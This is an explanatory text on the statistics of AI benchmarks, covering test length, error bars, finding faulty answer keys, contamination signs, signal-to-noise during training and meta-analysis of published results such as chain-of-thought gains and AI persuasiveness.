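A short test is easier to memorise than a long one. Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of *metabench*, and their scores on it rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points. Scores rose by 1.3 to 3.9 points when the answer options were in a different order, and by 0.4 to 3.3 points on a second version with different items. An evaluator who suspects memorisation can therefore compare a model's scores on the two versions. Adaptive tests draw on a larger pool of items, but they always start with the same item and tend to give strong models the same hard ones, so anyone with the published item parameters could work out which items to train on.

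Short tests also tend to miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of a benchmark's items, there is a 78% chance that 25 random items will include none of those answers. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 random items with no failures. Selecting the most informative items can make the problem worse, because an item that nearly every earlier model passed provides little information and is unlikely to be selected. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models had the same result, and Kipnis and colleagues removed very easy ones. Removing these items makes sense for estimating an average, but a new model might be the first to fail one of them.

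How informative an item is also changes as models improve. In simulations by Hofmann and colleagues, the most informative HellaSwag items changed from very easy ones early in training to very hard ones at the end. As the leading models improve, the most informative items in a fixed test likewise shift towards the harder ones, until most of the test's items are too easy for those models.

Calibrating new items normally means running many models on them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, a 2025 paper from a Stanford project, reduces this work by predicting an item's difficulty from its text. The researchers also trained a generator to write questions at a requested difficulty. Predicted difficulties still need checking against models' actual answers, especially for models unlike those used to train the predictor.

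### When a short test is enough

The required length depends mostly on how close the models are. For two models that take the same random items, the number needed to rank them correctly about 80% of the time is roughly

n = 0.71 × (D − g²) / g²

where g is the gap between their full scores and D is the share of items that one passes and the other fails. If D is 20%, a gap of 4 points requires about 90 items, a gap of 2 points about 350, and a gap of 1 point about 1,400.

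Tests on real models give similar results. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared random sampling with four other ways of selecting items. With ten items, no method could reliably (at least 80% of the time) rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Ten well-chosen items were enough for gaps of more than about 4 points. Ranking closer models often took as many as 250 items, and at that length random sampling was competitive with careful selection. For 51% of pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, a 25-item test was unlikely to preserve the ranking.

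A short test is therefore good enough for following a training run, discarding clearly worse versions, or checking a model against its own earlier results to see whether it has changed. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible, a 40-item test detected the change in 84% of runs.

The full benchmark is necessary when a new model is likely to outperform the models in the calibration set, when a decision depends on a gap of a point or two, or when a single rare failure would matter. If a full run is too expensive for a new leading model, a plain average over a few hundred random items is safer than a score from 25 selected ones. A developer can use the short test during training and the full benchmark before release, then add the full results to the calibration data for the next model.

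## Finding faulty items and unreliable rankings

Running every item in a benchmark does not make its ranking reliable. GPQA Diamond has 198 items, and a model's score would be somewhat different if the authors had written 198 other questions of the same kind. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 198 items has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If two such scores had independent errors, the gap between them would have a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4.0 points. The gap would have to exceed 7.9 points for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, and leading models are often closer than that.

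### Comparing models item by item

The two errors are not independent when both models take the same items, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap much the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the error from the differences on each item. For right-or-wrong items the result is

standard error of the gap = √((D − g²) / n)

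where *g* is the gap and *D* is the share of items that only one of the two models passes. Suppose one model passes 158 of the 198 items and another passes 146. The first passes 20 items that the second fails, and the second passes 8 that the first fails. The gap is 6.1 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% interval from −2.2 to 14.4, so the models could be equal. The item-by-item comparison gives 0.9 to 11.2, which is fairly good evidence that the first model is better.

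This calculation needs item-level results, but readers who have only the averages can usually use the standard error of a single score as an estimate of the standard error of the gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models item by item and found that the two standard errors were about the same on most benchmarks. For two models near 80% on 198 items, this gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the gap, instead of the 4.0 points obtained by treating the scores as independent.

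Part of the remaining error comes from the models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging over several attempts reduces this part. The table gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks.

| Comparison | Smallest statistically significant gap |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt per task | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged attempts | 8 points |
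| Item by item, one attempt per task | 8 points |
| Item by item, averaged attempts | 2 to 4 points |

A few attempts per question are usually enough. In Miller's example, where a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute. It makes the answers repeatable, but in the same example the total variance stays the same, because every chance above 50% becomes a certain pass and every other chance a certain failure.

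The spread between five runs on the same questions measures only how much the model's answers vary, not the error from the choice of questions. Even this run-to-run variation can be larger than the usual formula implies, as *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The paper's improved statistical model hardly changed the ranking of agents, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

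Related questions increase the standard error further. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what a test of 1,000 independent questions would give. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

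### How a wrong answer key shows up

All these formulas assume that the marks are right. Suppose an item asks, "A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" The correct answer is $100, but the official key is $96, the result of adding 20% to $80.

| Model | Score on the other items | Answer | Mark with the official key | Mark with the correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 90% | $100 | 0 | 1 |
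| H | 85% | $100 | 0 | 1 |
| I | 80% | $100 | 0 | 1 |
| J | 70% | $100 | 0 | 1 |
| K | 60% | $96 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 50% | $96 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 40% | $64 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 30% | $96 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with score on the other items | | | −0.62 | 0.89 |

If an item's official answer key is wrong, weaker models can score higher on it than stronger ones, which makes its discrimination negative. Correcting the key then reverses the sign. An ambiguous question can produce the same pattern if strong models answer according to a second reading that its writer missed.

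Eight AI models are too few for this check. An item unrelated to ability would have a correlation of −0.62 or lower about 5% of the time, so a thousand such items would produce about 50 false alarms. Fitting a full item response model requires even more AI models, because its discrimination estimates are unstable in small samples.

If every model passes an item, or every model fails it, the correlation is undefined and the item gives no information about differences between those models. Items that every model fails are still worth reading, because the answer key may be wrong.

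### How often the flagged items are really faulty

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) tested this approach on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each. If a single average score adequately summarises a benchmark, its items should all correlate positively with one another. The researchers therefore calculated each item's average correlation with the rest and gave the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark to reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed serious flaws in 42 of the 50 items (84%).

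That is more impressive if flaws are rare. Earlier reviewers had found 88 invalid questions among 997 from GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, so 50 random questions would include about four. But those reviewers looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues also counted marking errors, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, nearly all because of the marking. In one case, the marking program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices with two decimal places.

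Other faults were harder to spot from the question alone. One prompt in a safety test was a request for a story with an unpleasant stereotype about a "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and got better marks for it. In a Thai exam, software had misread a 7 as a 3 on the scanned page, which removed the correct option.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted the four-parameter form to each item twice, with an upper limit of 1 and then of 0. If the second version fits better, models become less likely to match the answer key as their ability rises. This test flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, excluding items with no single best answer. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared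 with 3% of unflagged items.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because GPT-5.4 classified keys as wrong using the judgements of several strong models. Both the method and the check therefore rely on strong models being right. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten most able models gave a different answer from the key, reached 91.5% on its top 200. With only seven models in the data, simple counting did slightly better than the statistical method.

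Many of the errors came from older data sets that benchmark developers had reused without checking. Others came from mechanical rules for choosing the "better" of two answers. In RM-Bench, for example, some official best answers were so short that a detailed answer with a planted error could seem better.

### Signs that a model has seen the answers

Unexpected success on hard items can suggest contamination. Under the Rasch form, a model with an ability of 0 has about a 5% chance of passing an item of difficulty 3, so it should pass about one in twenty such items. If it passes ten of twenty, it may have seen them in training, or it may be unusually good at that kind of question. The response matrix alone isn't enough to tell which, but testing the model on reworded versions of those items would help.

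Agreement with a wrong key is a more telling sign, because greater ability shouldn't lead a model to a wrong answer. Land and Bikel looked at six reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public data sets, which could have included test items. They could also have tuned it to the benchmark, or it might share whatever bias produced the wrong keys.

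### What PSN-IRT found

The neural estimator PSN-IRT comes from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of benchmark quality. The study fitted the four-parameter form with PSN-IRT to 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items in total. The table shows averages for six of the benchmarks. The last column gives the slope of the success curve at the ability of the best model tested.

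| Benchmark | Difficulty | Floor | Upper limit | Slope at the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | −1.16 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| MMLU | −0.84 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| MATH | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.014 |
| TheoremQA (university theorems) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

**Saturation.** The slopes are all close to zero. At the best model's ability level, the chance of success on an average GSM8K item rises by only 0.4 percentage points per unit of ability, so a better model would hardly score higher.

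**Difficulty ceilings.** Eight of the 11 benchmarks had an average difficulty below 0. Even the harder benchmarks contained many items with a difficulty around 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. Those models included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, so the gap is wider for current models.

**Contamination.** Some items had a much higher floor than guessing would explain. A four-option question about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had a floor of 0.75, and its text was available online.

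The main weakness is that Zhou and colleagues had only 12 models, four of them weak. The floor depends mostly on the weak models, so a figure of 0.75 could simply mean that three of those four answered correctly. The contamination finding therefore justifies little more than investigating particular items.

The upper limits are doubtful for a similar reason. Zhou and colleagues take the low limits for GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA as evidence of badly designed questions. If the limit on GPQA Diamond were 0.64, no model could average much more than 64%, but Claude Mythos 5 has since scored 94.1%. The 12 models were apparently too weak to show what a stronger one could do, so their small slopes on this benchmark don't show that it was saturated either.

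The researchers also tried to improve the ranking by keeping only the 1,000 most informative items. Among the stronger models, its agreement with a ranking based on people's preferences (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.90. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs, with the two rankings agreeing on the order of 13 pairs before the change and 20 after it. Such a large improvement in such a small group needs to be repeated with other models.

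### Rankings that depend on the settings

A benchmark with perfect items can still produce an unreliable ranking. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025), in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory*, report that much of the variation in model rankings comes from implementation choices that aren't visible in published scores, and that small changes to them can reorder the models. They call this the "benchmark iceberg". *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that sensitivity to small changes in the input systematically inflates or deflates scores, even for a capable model like GPT-4.1.

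A longer test doesn't solve this, just as it doesn't solve harness differences. If the settings shift each model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two models near 80% has a standard error of 4.0 points on a test with 198 items, and still 2.9 points on the much longer MMLU-Pro.

To check a ranking, an analyst can run a few models under several reasonable settings and give each combination of model and settings its own row in the response matrix. If one model's results under two settings differ by more than the gap between neighbouring models, the order of those neighbours is not established. Differences between contributors or model families are a separate issue, because they may reflect real differences in ability.

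### Signal and noise during training

Developers often choose between training methods by trying them on small models first. This works only if the benchmark can detect differences between the small models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a simple measure of this:

- **Signal** is the gap between the best and worst models trained with similar computing power, divided by the average score.
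- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved versions, or checkpoints, divided by their average.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. The researchers calculated it for 25 small models, each trained on a different collection of text. They also checked how often even smaller models correctly predicted which of two collections would give the better result. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

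| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct predictions | Ratio with bits-per-byte | Correct predictions with bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68% | 61.8 | 85% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 74% | 25.1 | 96% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |

On GSM8K, the range from the worst model to the best (the signal) was only 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single model's checkpoints (the noise). A developer who used those scores to choose training data would have done no better than chance. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in how often predictions were correct, while signal and noise separately explained little. TriviaQA is an exception, with a high ratio but mediocre predictions.

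The last two columns replace the usual score with bits-per-byte, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. Small models that solve almost no problems can still differ in the probability they assign to correct solutions, so this score picks up differences that accuracy misses. But the predictions are about later bits-per-byte results, so they don't show which model will eventually solve more problems.

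Heineman and colleagues tried two other fixes. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised the share for MMLU by 2.6 points. They suggest that a low ratio may also indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would overlap by chance, so this is weak evidence.

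The ratio also leaves out the error from the choice of questions, since every checkpoint answers the same ones. A high ratio means a benchmark gives a stable order on its own questions, but that order could change on a new set.

### Noisy, saturated or invalid

| Problem | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | The order of models changes between runs, checkpoints or samples of items | Compare item by item, average several attempts, add items |
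| Saturated | Leading models pass almost everything | Add harder items |
| Invalid | Results are stable, but keys or marking are wrong, or the items measure a different ability | Correct the keys or marking, rewrite the items, or rename the benchmark |

Using the wrong repair wastes effort. Running a saturated benchmark ten times gives a very precise score but does little to show which leading model is better. Adding a thousand questions with the same marking error makes the wrong result look more certain.

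Item response models can make it less obvious that a benchmark is saturated. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one safety benchmark, yet their estimated abilities were spread widely, from 1.19 to 6.06. The items provide little information about models that pass nearly all of them, so the order at the top depends on a handful of failures and needs to be confirmed on harder items.

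On a saturated benchmark, faulty items can account for most of the remaining failures, so the ranking of the best models may depend mainly on mistakes in the test. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before other researchers corrected the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

### Why statistics alone should not decide what to delete

An item can correlate negatively with the rest because it measures something the others don't. In WildJailbreak, for example, Ai2 found that the 250 harmless prompts measure something different from the 2,000 harmful ones. Among models that differ mainly in how readily they refuse, the strictest would get the highest total scores but fail the largest number of harmless prompts. Removing items with negative correlations would then delete the harmless prompts, and a model that refused everything would score 100%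 instead of 89%.

Hard questions with a tempting wrong answer can also be flagged by mistake. Weak models may guess at random and sometimes be right, while stronger ones all choose the tempting answer. Land and Bikel point out that a wrong answer key produces the same pattern in the response data, so they treat their flagged items as a list for people to review.

The reviewer should solve the question before looking at the answer key, and read several models' full answers to catch marking errors. If the key or the marking is wrong, the analyst can correct it and mark the stored answers again. It makes sense to delete a question that nobody can repair, such as one about a missing diagram. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find suspicious items, and updating the set of models every three months. Publishing scores with and without the disputed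 items lets readers see whether the ranking depends on them.

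## Combining results across papers

The evidence on some questions about AI models is spread across many papers. For example, hundreds of papers test whether a prompting technique raises scores, each using its own methods on a few models and benchmarks. Meta-analysis combines such results. It needs only the published effects, so an analyst can use it when nobody has released item-level data.

### The procedure

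A meta-analysis usually has seven steps:

1. State the question. Reviewers specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, as Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *MetaSyn*. For a prompting technique, these could be current language models, the technique, a plain prompt, and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.
2. Search for papers, and record the databases, search terms and end date so that others can repeat the search.
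3. Decide which papers to include, using rules written before seeing the results.
4. Extract each paper's effect and its standard error, along with details that might explain differences, such as the model and the benchmark.
5. Combine the effects, giving more weight to the precise ones.
6. Measure how much the effects vary beyond sampling error, and look for the causes.
7. Test whether results seem to be missing, and whether the conclusion depends on a single paper.

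In AI research, the effect being combined is often a difference within one paper, such as a model's score with a technique minus its score without it. A gap between one paper's 70% and another's 62% might only reflect different harnesses. If a paper ran both versions in the same way, most of that distortion cancels out.

The analyst also has to choose a scale, such as percentage points or log-odds. A rise from 40% to 46% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both gains of 6 points, but the second removes more than half of the remaining errors and is four times as large in log-odds (0.98 against 0.25). Results that agree in percentage points can therefore disagree in log-odds, and vice versa.

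### Fixed and random effects

Suppose three papers report gains of 2, 6 and 12 points from the same technique, with standard errors of 1, 2 and 3 points. There are two common ways to average them.

| | Gain | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 39% |
| Paper 2 | 6 | 2 | 18% | 34% |
| Paper 3 | 12 | 3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mean gain | | | 3.6 | 6.1 |
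| Standard error of the mean | | | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 95% interval | | | 1.9 to 5.2 | 0.8 to 11.3 |

The fixed-effect method assumes that the technique has the same true effect in all three papers, so the results differ only because of sampling error. It weights each paper's result by 1/s², where s is the result's standard error. If this assumption holds, the weighted mean of 3.6 is the best estimate of the true effect.

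To check the assumption, add up the squared distances from the fixed-effect mean, each divided by the paper's squared standard error:

Q = sum of (gain − mean)² / s²

If the three papers' results differed only because of sampling error, Q would average 2, one less than the number of papers. Here it is 11.8. I² estimates how much of the variation between the results comes from real differences in effect. It is the share of Q above its expected value, (11.8 − 2) / 11.8, or 83%, so the assumption of a single true effect looks wrong.

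The random-effects method assumes instead that each paper has its own true effect, drawn from a wider population of possible settings. It estimates the standard deviation of those true effects, τ, and weights each paper by 1/(s² + τ²). A standard formula gives

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of w − (sum of w²) / (sum of w))

where k is the number of papers and the w's are the fixed-effect weights before conversion to percentages. In the example, τ is 4.1 points. The mean of 6.1 estimates the average effect across that population of settings. If the estimates were exactly right, about two thirds of settings would have a true gain between 1.9 and 10.2 points.

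The random-effects interval is much wider because three papers are a small sample of settings whose true effects vary a lot. Even if each paper had tested the technique on unlimited items, the standard error of the mean would fall only from 2.7 to 4.1/√3, or 2.4 points. Only more papers can reduce it much further. The standard error of 2.7 is also too small, because its calculation treats τ as known. The Knapp–Hartung adjustment, a common correction for small numbers of studies, widens the interval to between −6.1 and 18.3, so these three papers do not establish that the technique helps on average.

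I² is easy to misread as the size of the disagreement, but it also depends on the standard errors. If all three standard errors were half as large, I² would rise to 96% even if the gains stayed the same, while τ would hardly change, at 4.5 points. τ is also in the same units as the gains, which makes it more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the technique.

### Looking for missing results

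Researchers are more likely to publish a technique that seems to work. Suppose a technique has no effect and each test of it has a standard error of 2 points. The published gains would average 1.6 points if only positive results were published, and 4.7 points if only statistically significant gains were.

This kind of selection favours large effects in noisy studies, which need them to look impressive. To check for it, analysts plot effects against standard errors. Without selection, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with the noisy studies scattered widely on both sides of the mean. Egger's test checks whether effects rise or fall with the standard error. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many results would be needed to make the funnel symmetrical, adds them and recalculates the mean.

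In the example, papers with larger standard errors report larger gains. A weighted straight line through the three results predicts a gain of −2.8 points for a study with no sampling error. Three papers are far too few for this test (ten is a usual minimum), but the pattern is a reason for caution about the random-effects mean, which is higher than the fixed-effect mean because it gives more weight to the noisiest paper.

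A funnel plot can be lopsided even when researchers have published every result. Short benchmarks give noisy results, and some of them, such as mathematics competitions with 30 problems, are also hard. If a technique helps more on hard problems, the noisier studies will show larger gains.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 data sets. Sprague and colleagues found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

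That analysis relied on manual extraction. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o instead in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*. They gathered 18,127 results from 1,737 papers posted in 2023 and 2024, covering four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4o extracted results from the papers' tables and searched the text for details such as the prompting method. This took a day and cost under $500. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed about 350 hours for the extraction alone.

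Two doctoral students checked 40 records against the papers. The model's name was right in 100% of cases, the score in 98.8% and the prompting method in 86.3%. Accuracy on the prompting method matters most here because that field determines which results count as chain-of-thought. With only 40 records, the 95% interval for that accuracy is roughly 72% to 94%. The students checked only records already in the database, so they couldn't tell how many results the program had missed. About 30% of the records don't give the prompting method and half don't give the number of examples, apparently because the papers didn't report them.

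Park and colleagues then compared chain-of-thought with direct prompting wherever one table contained both, for the same model and benchmark.

| Type of task | Average gain, all papers | Average gain, peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| Symbolic and algorithmic tasks | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | 2.2 | 3.3 |
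| Text classification | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Only the first two rows were statistically significant in both columns after correction for multiple tests. Park and colleagues say this reproduces the 2024 finding. It does for mathematics and symbolic tasks, but the gain in logical reasoning was small. The two collections probably share some papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication on new data.

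The database also covers prompts that include example questions with answers. Examples helped most on coding tasks and on tasks with images or sound, and only modestly in mathematics. In chain-of-thought prompts, adding examples raised scores by a median of 3.0 points, and using more examples instead of fewer raised them by 3.1. Park and colleagues infer that having examples matters more than their number, but the 3.1-point gain suggests that the number matters too, unless most of the "fewer" prompts had none.

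### What counts as the baseline

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answering did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. Many models reason even when asked for the answer alone, so the baseline already includes some of the benefit.

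To measure the effect, the researchers gave 29 open-weight models two kinds of baseline. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after 16 tokens, or a few words. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, 43% of answers in the requested baseline were longer than 16 tokens, and about two thirds of the long answers sampled contained a reasoning step.

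Chain-of-thought raised the competition mathematics score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. Among the 29 open models, switching baselines changed which model gained more in about a fifth of pairs. It also reversed the average effect of putting five solved questions in a GSM8K prompt, which was −5.7 points with the requested baseline and +2.9 with the forced one. The examples showed answers without working, and models that saw them almost never reasoned without being asked. This lowered accuracy in the requested baseline but not in the forced one, which already prevented reasoning. It may also explain some of the weak effect of examples on mathematics in Park's data.

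The forced baseline measures how much written reasoning improves results, while the requested baseline measures how much a user gains by asking for it. An average of the two measures neither, so a meta-analysis should choose one or report them separately. Ariel and colleagues suggest correcting the forced-baseline gain by multiplying it by the share of requested answers that were short. For Qwen4-Max, this gives 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction failed on HotpotQA, where long answers are often just long names, and it is hard to apply to older papers because they seldom report answer length.

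The original question is also becoming less relevant. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that reasoning models work step by step without being prompted, and that explicit instructions to do so may interfere. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that on visual perception tasks, chain-of-thought had little effect or made results worse.

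### A full meta-analysis: are AI models more persuasive than people?

Sprague's and Park's analyses reported average gains without all the formal steps of a meta-analysis. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) followed all of these steps in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They searched five databases for experiments that compared the persuasiveness of language models and people, and found 199 records, or 112 without duplicates. They excluded 63 based on title and abstract, 38 because of study design, and 4 because the published statistics were insufficient and their authors did not supply the missing data. This left seven studies, with 12 effects and 17,422 participants.

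The studies measured different outcomes, such as support for a policy or willingness to comply with a request, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The random-effects mean was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If outcomes are normally distributed, this means that a random participant persuaded by AI would show a stronger effect than one persuaded by a human about 50.6% of the time.

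I² was 76%, which indicates real differences between studies that the average doesn't show. Egger's test indicated that small studies had different effects from large ones (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no missing results. One small study that used personalised messages and found a large positive effect may account for this difference. The overall effect was not statistically significant whichever study was left out.

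The researchers then looked for causes of the variation between studies. The language model, the subject and the format (a single message or a conversation) each explained little alone. Together they explained 82% of the variance, and conversations appeared much more persuasive than single messages. The researchers warn about overfitting, and the problem is serious. The 12 effects in the published list of studies cover only seven combinations of language model, format and subject, and the statistical model has six parameters, so it could reproduce almost any seven averages. It also estimates that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

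*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis by giving the same question to a system of AI agents, which reached a different conclusion. The system found 8 studies with 20 effects and calculated a mean effect of 0.143, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. It included five of the seven original studies, missed one and could not open the other. Of the three studies it added, two were relevant and the third was about which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them.

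Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two estimates as similar because they differ by less than 0.20. By that standard, any result between −0.18 and 0.22 would have counted as similar to the original, including one in which people were clearly more persuasive. The conclusion changed from no detectable difference to a statistically significant advantage for AI. The two analyses included different studies, but this explains only some of the change, because the system and the researchers also got different numbers from the same experiments. Their values for the seven effects that appeared in both analyses correlated at 0.69.

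Neither average is very informative about current models. Five of the original 12 effects come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI using a strategy that had worked best in earlier research outperformed randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 percentage points (interval 6.7 to 9.7). Adding this result to the older ones would average over several generations of models, but most readers want to know about the latest. It would be more useful to include the model's release date in the analysis or restrict the analysis to recent models.

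### Dependent results and missing standard errors

The basic formulas assume that effects are independent. AI papers routinely break this assumption by testing one technique on several models and benchmarks, so the results share prompts, software and researchers. Five of the seven persuasion studies contributed two effects each.

The simplest solution is to average the effects within each paper first. A three-level model keeps more detail by separating sampling error, variation between effects in one experiment, and variation between experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used this model to combine 1,955 effects from 451 experiments in 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Each experiment contributed about four effects on average. If effects from the same experiment correlated at 0.5, the 1,955 effects would be equivalent to about 730 independent ones,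 according to the formula used earlier for related AI models.

Their results also show how much the baseline matters. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. It is also probably too negative, since choosing the better of two noisy averages tends to overestimate the baseline.

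Results from separate papers can also be dependent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o account for 94% of the results in Park's database. If fifty papers test GPT-4 on the same arithmetic questions, they show how much the result varies between research groups and prompts, but they all measure the same model. A three-level meta-analysis that groups results by paper does not correct for this dependence. The analyst can add a level for the AI model, or leave out one AI model or benchmark at a time to see whether the average changes.

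Papers often omit standard errors, which can be difficult to recover from published averages. Suppose a technique raises a model's score from 60% to 66% on 500 items. The item-by-item formula given earlier also requires the share of items whose result changed, which the averages don't show. If the technique only corrected mistakes, the standard error is 1.1 points. If it also broke as many correct answers as the two averages allow, the standard error is 3.8 points. The paper's fixed-effect weight would be 13 times as large in the first case as in the second. When item-level results are unavailable, the analyst can run the meta-analysis once with each value, or give all papers equal weight and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers.

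No formula can correct for a baseline that researchers never tried to make strong. If they tested twenty versions of their own prompt and one plain prompt, reporting the best of the twenty favours their technique even if all twenty are equally good. A useful check is to compare the gains reported in papers that introduced a technique with those in later papers that used it only as a baseline, whose authors had no stake in its success.

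### Errors in automated extraction

Language models have made large meta-analyses easier to do, but errors in extracting data from papers can make the results unreliable. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five scientific fields. They measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the correct records and adds few wrong ones. The models did fairly well on single facts, with an average F1 of 0.70 for sample size. Both models scored 0.00 on complete records, which linked two variables with the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size.

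This zero may exaggerate the failure. A record counted only if every field matched, and the paper's error analysis gives recall of 0.32 to 0.45 on the same task, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of zero unless the recall figures include partial matches. The types of error are more informative than the score. About 16% of the wrong variable pairs swapped the cause and the outcome. The equivalent mistake in a meta-analysis of prompting would be to swap a technique and its baseline, which would turn a gain into a loss. In other cases, the model took a number from the paper but attached it to the wrong analysis.

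Omissions also distort totals. The nine medical papers had 1,391,776 participants, 1,323,052 of them in one study. Omitting that paper would reduce the average sample size from about 155,000 to 8,600.

Newer models do much better, at least when people choose the papers and write detailed instructions. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models extract data from 18 articles on how calcium binds to a heart protein. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the expected details right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. Overall, the models got the binding values right about 99% of the time when they had found the measurement, but they got the type of protein preparation right only 81% of the time. The models' answers also revealed several mistakes in the human reference data.

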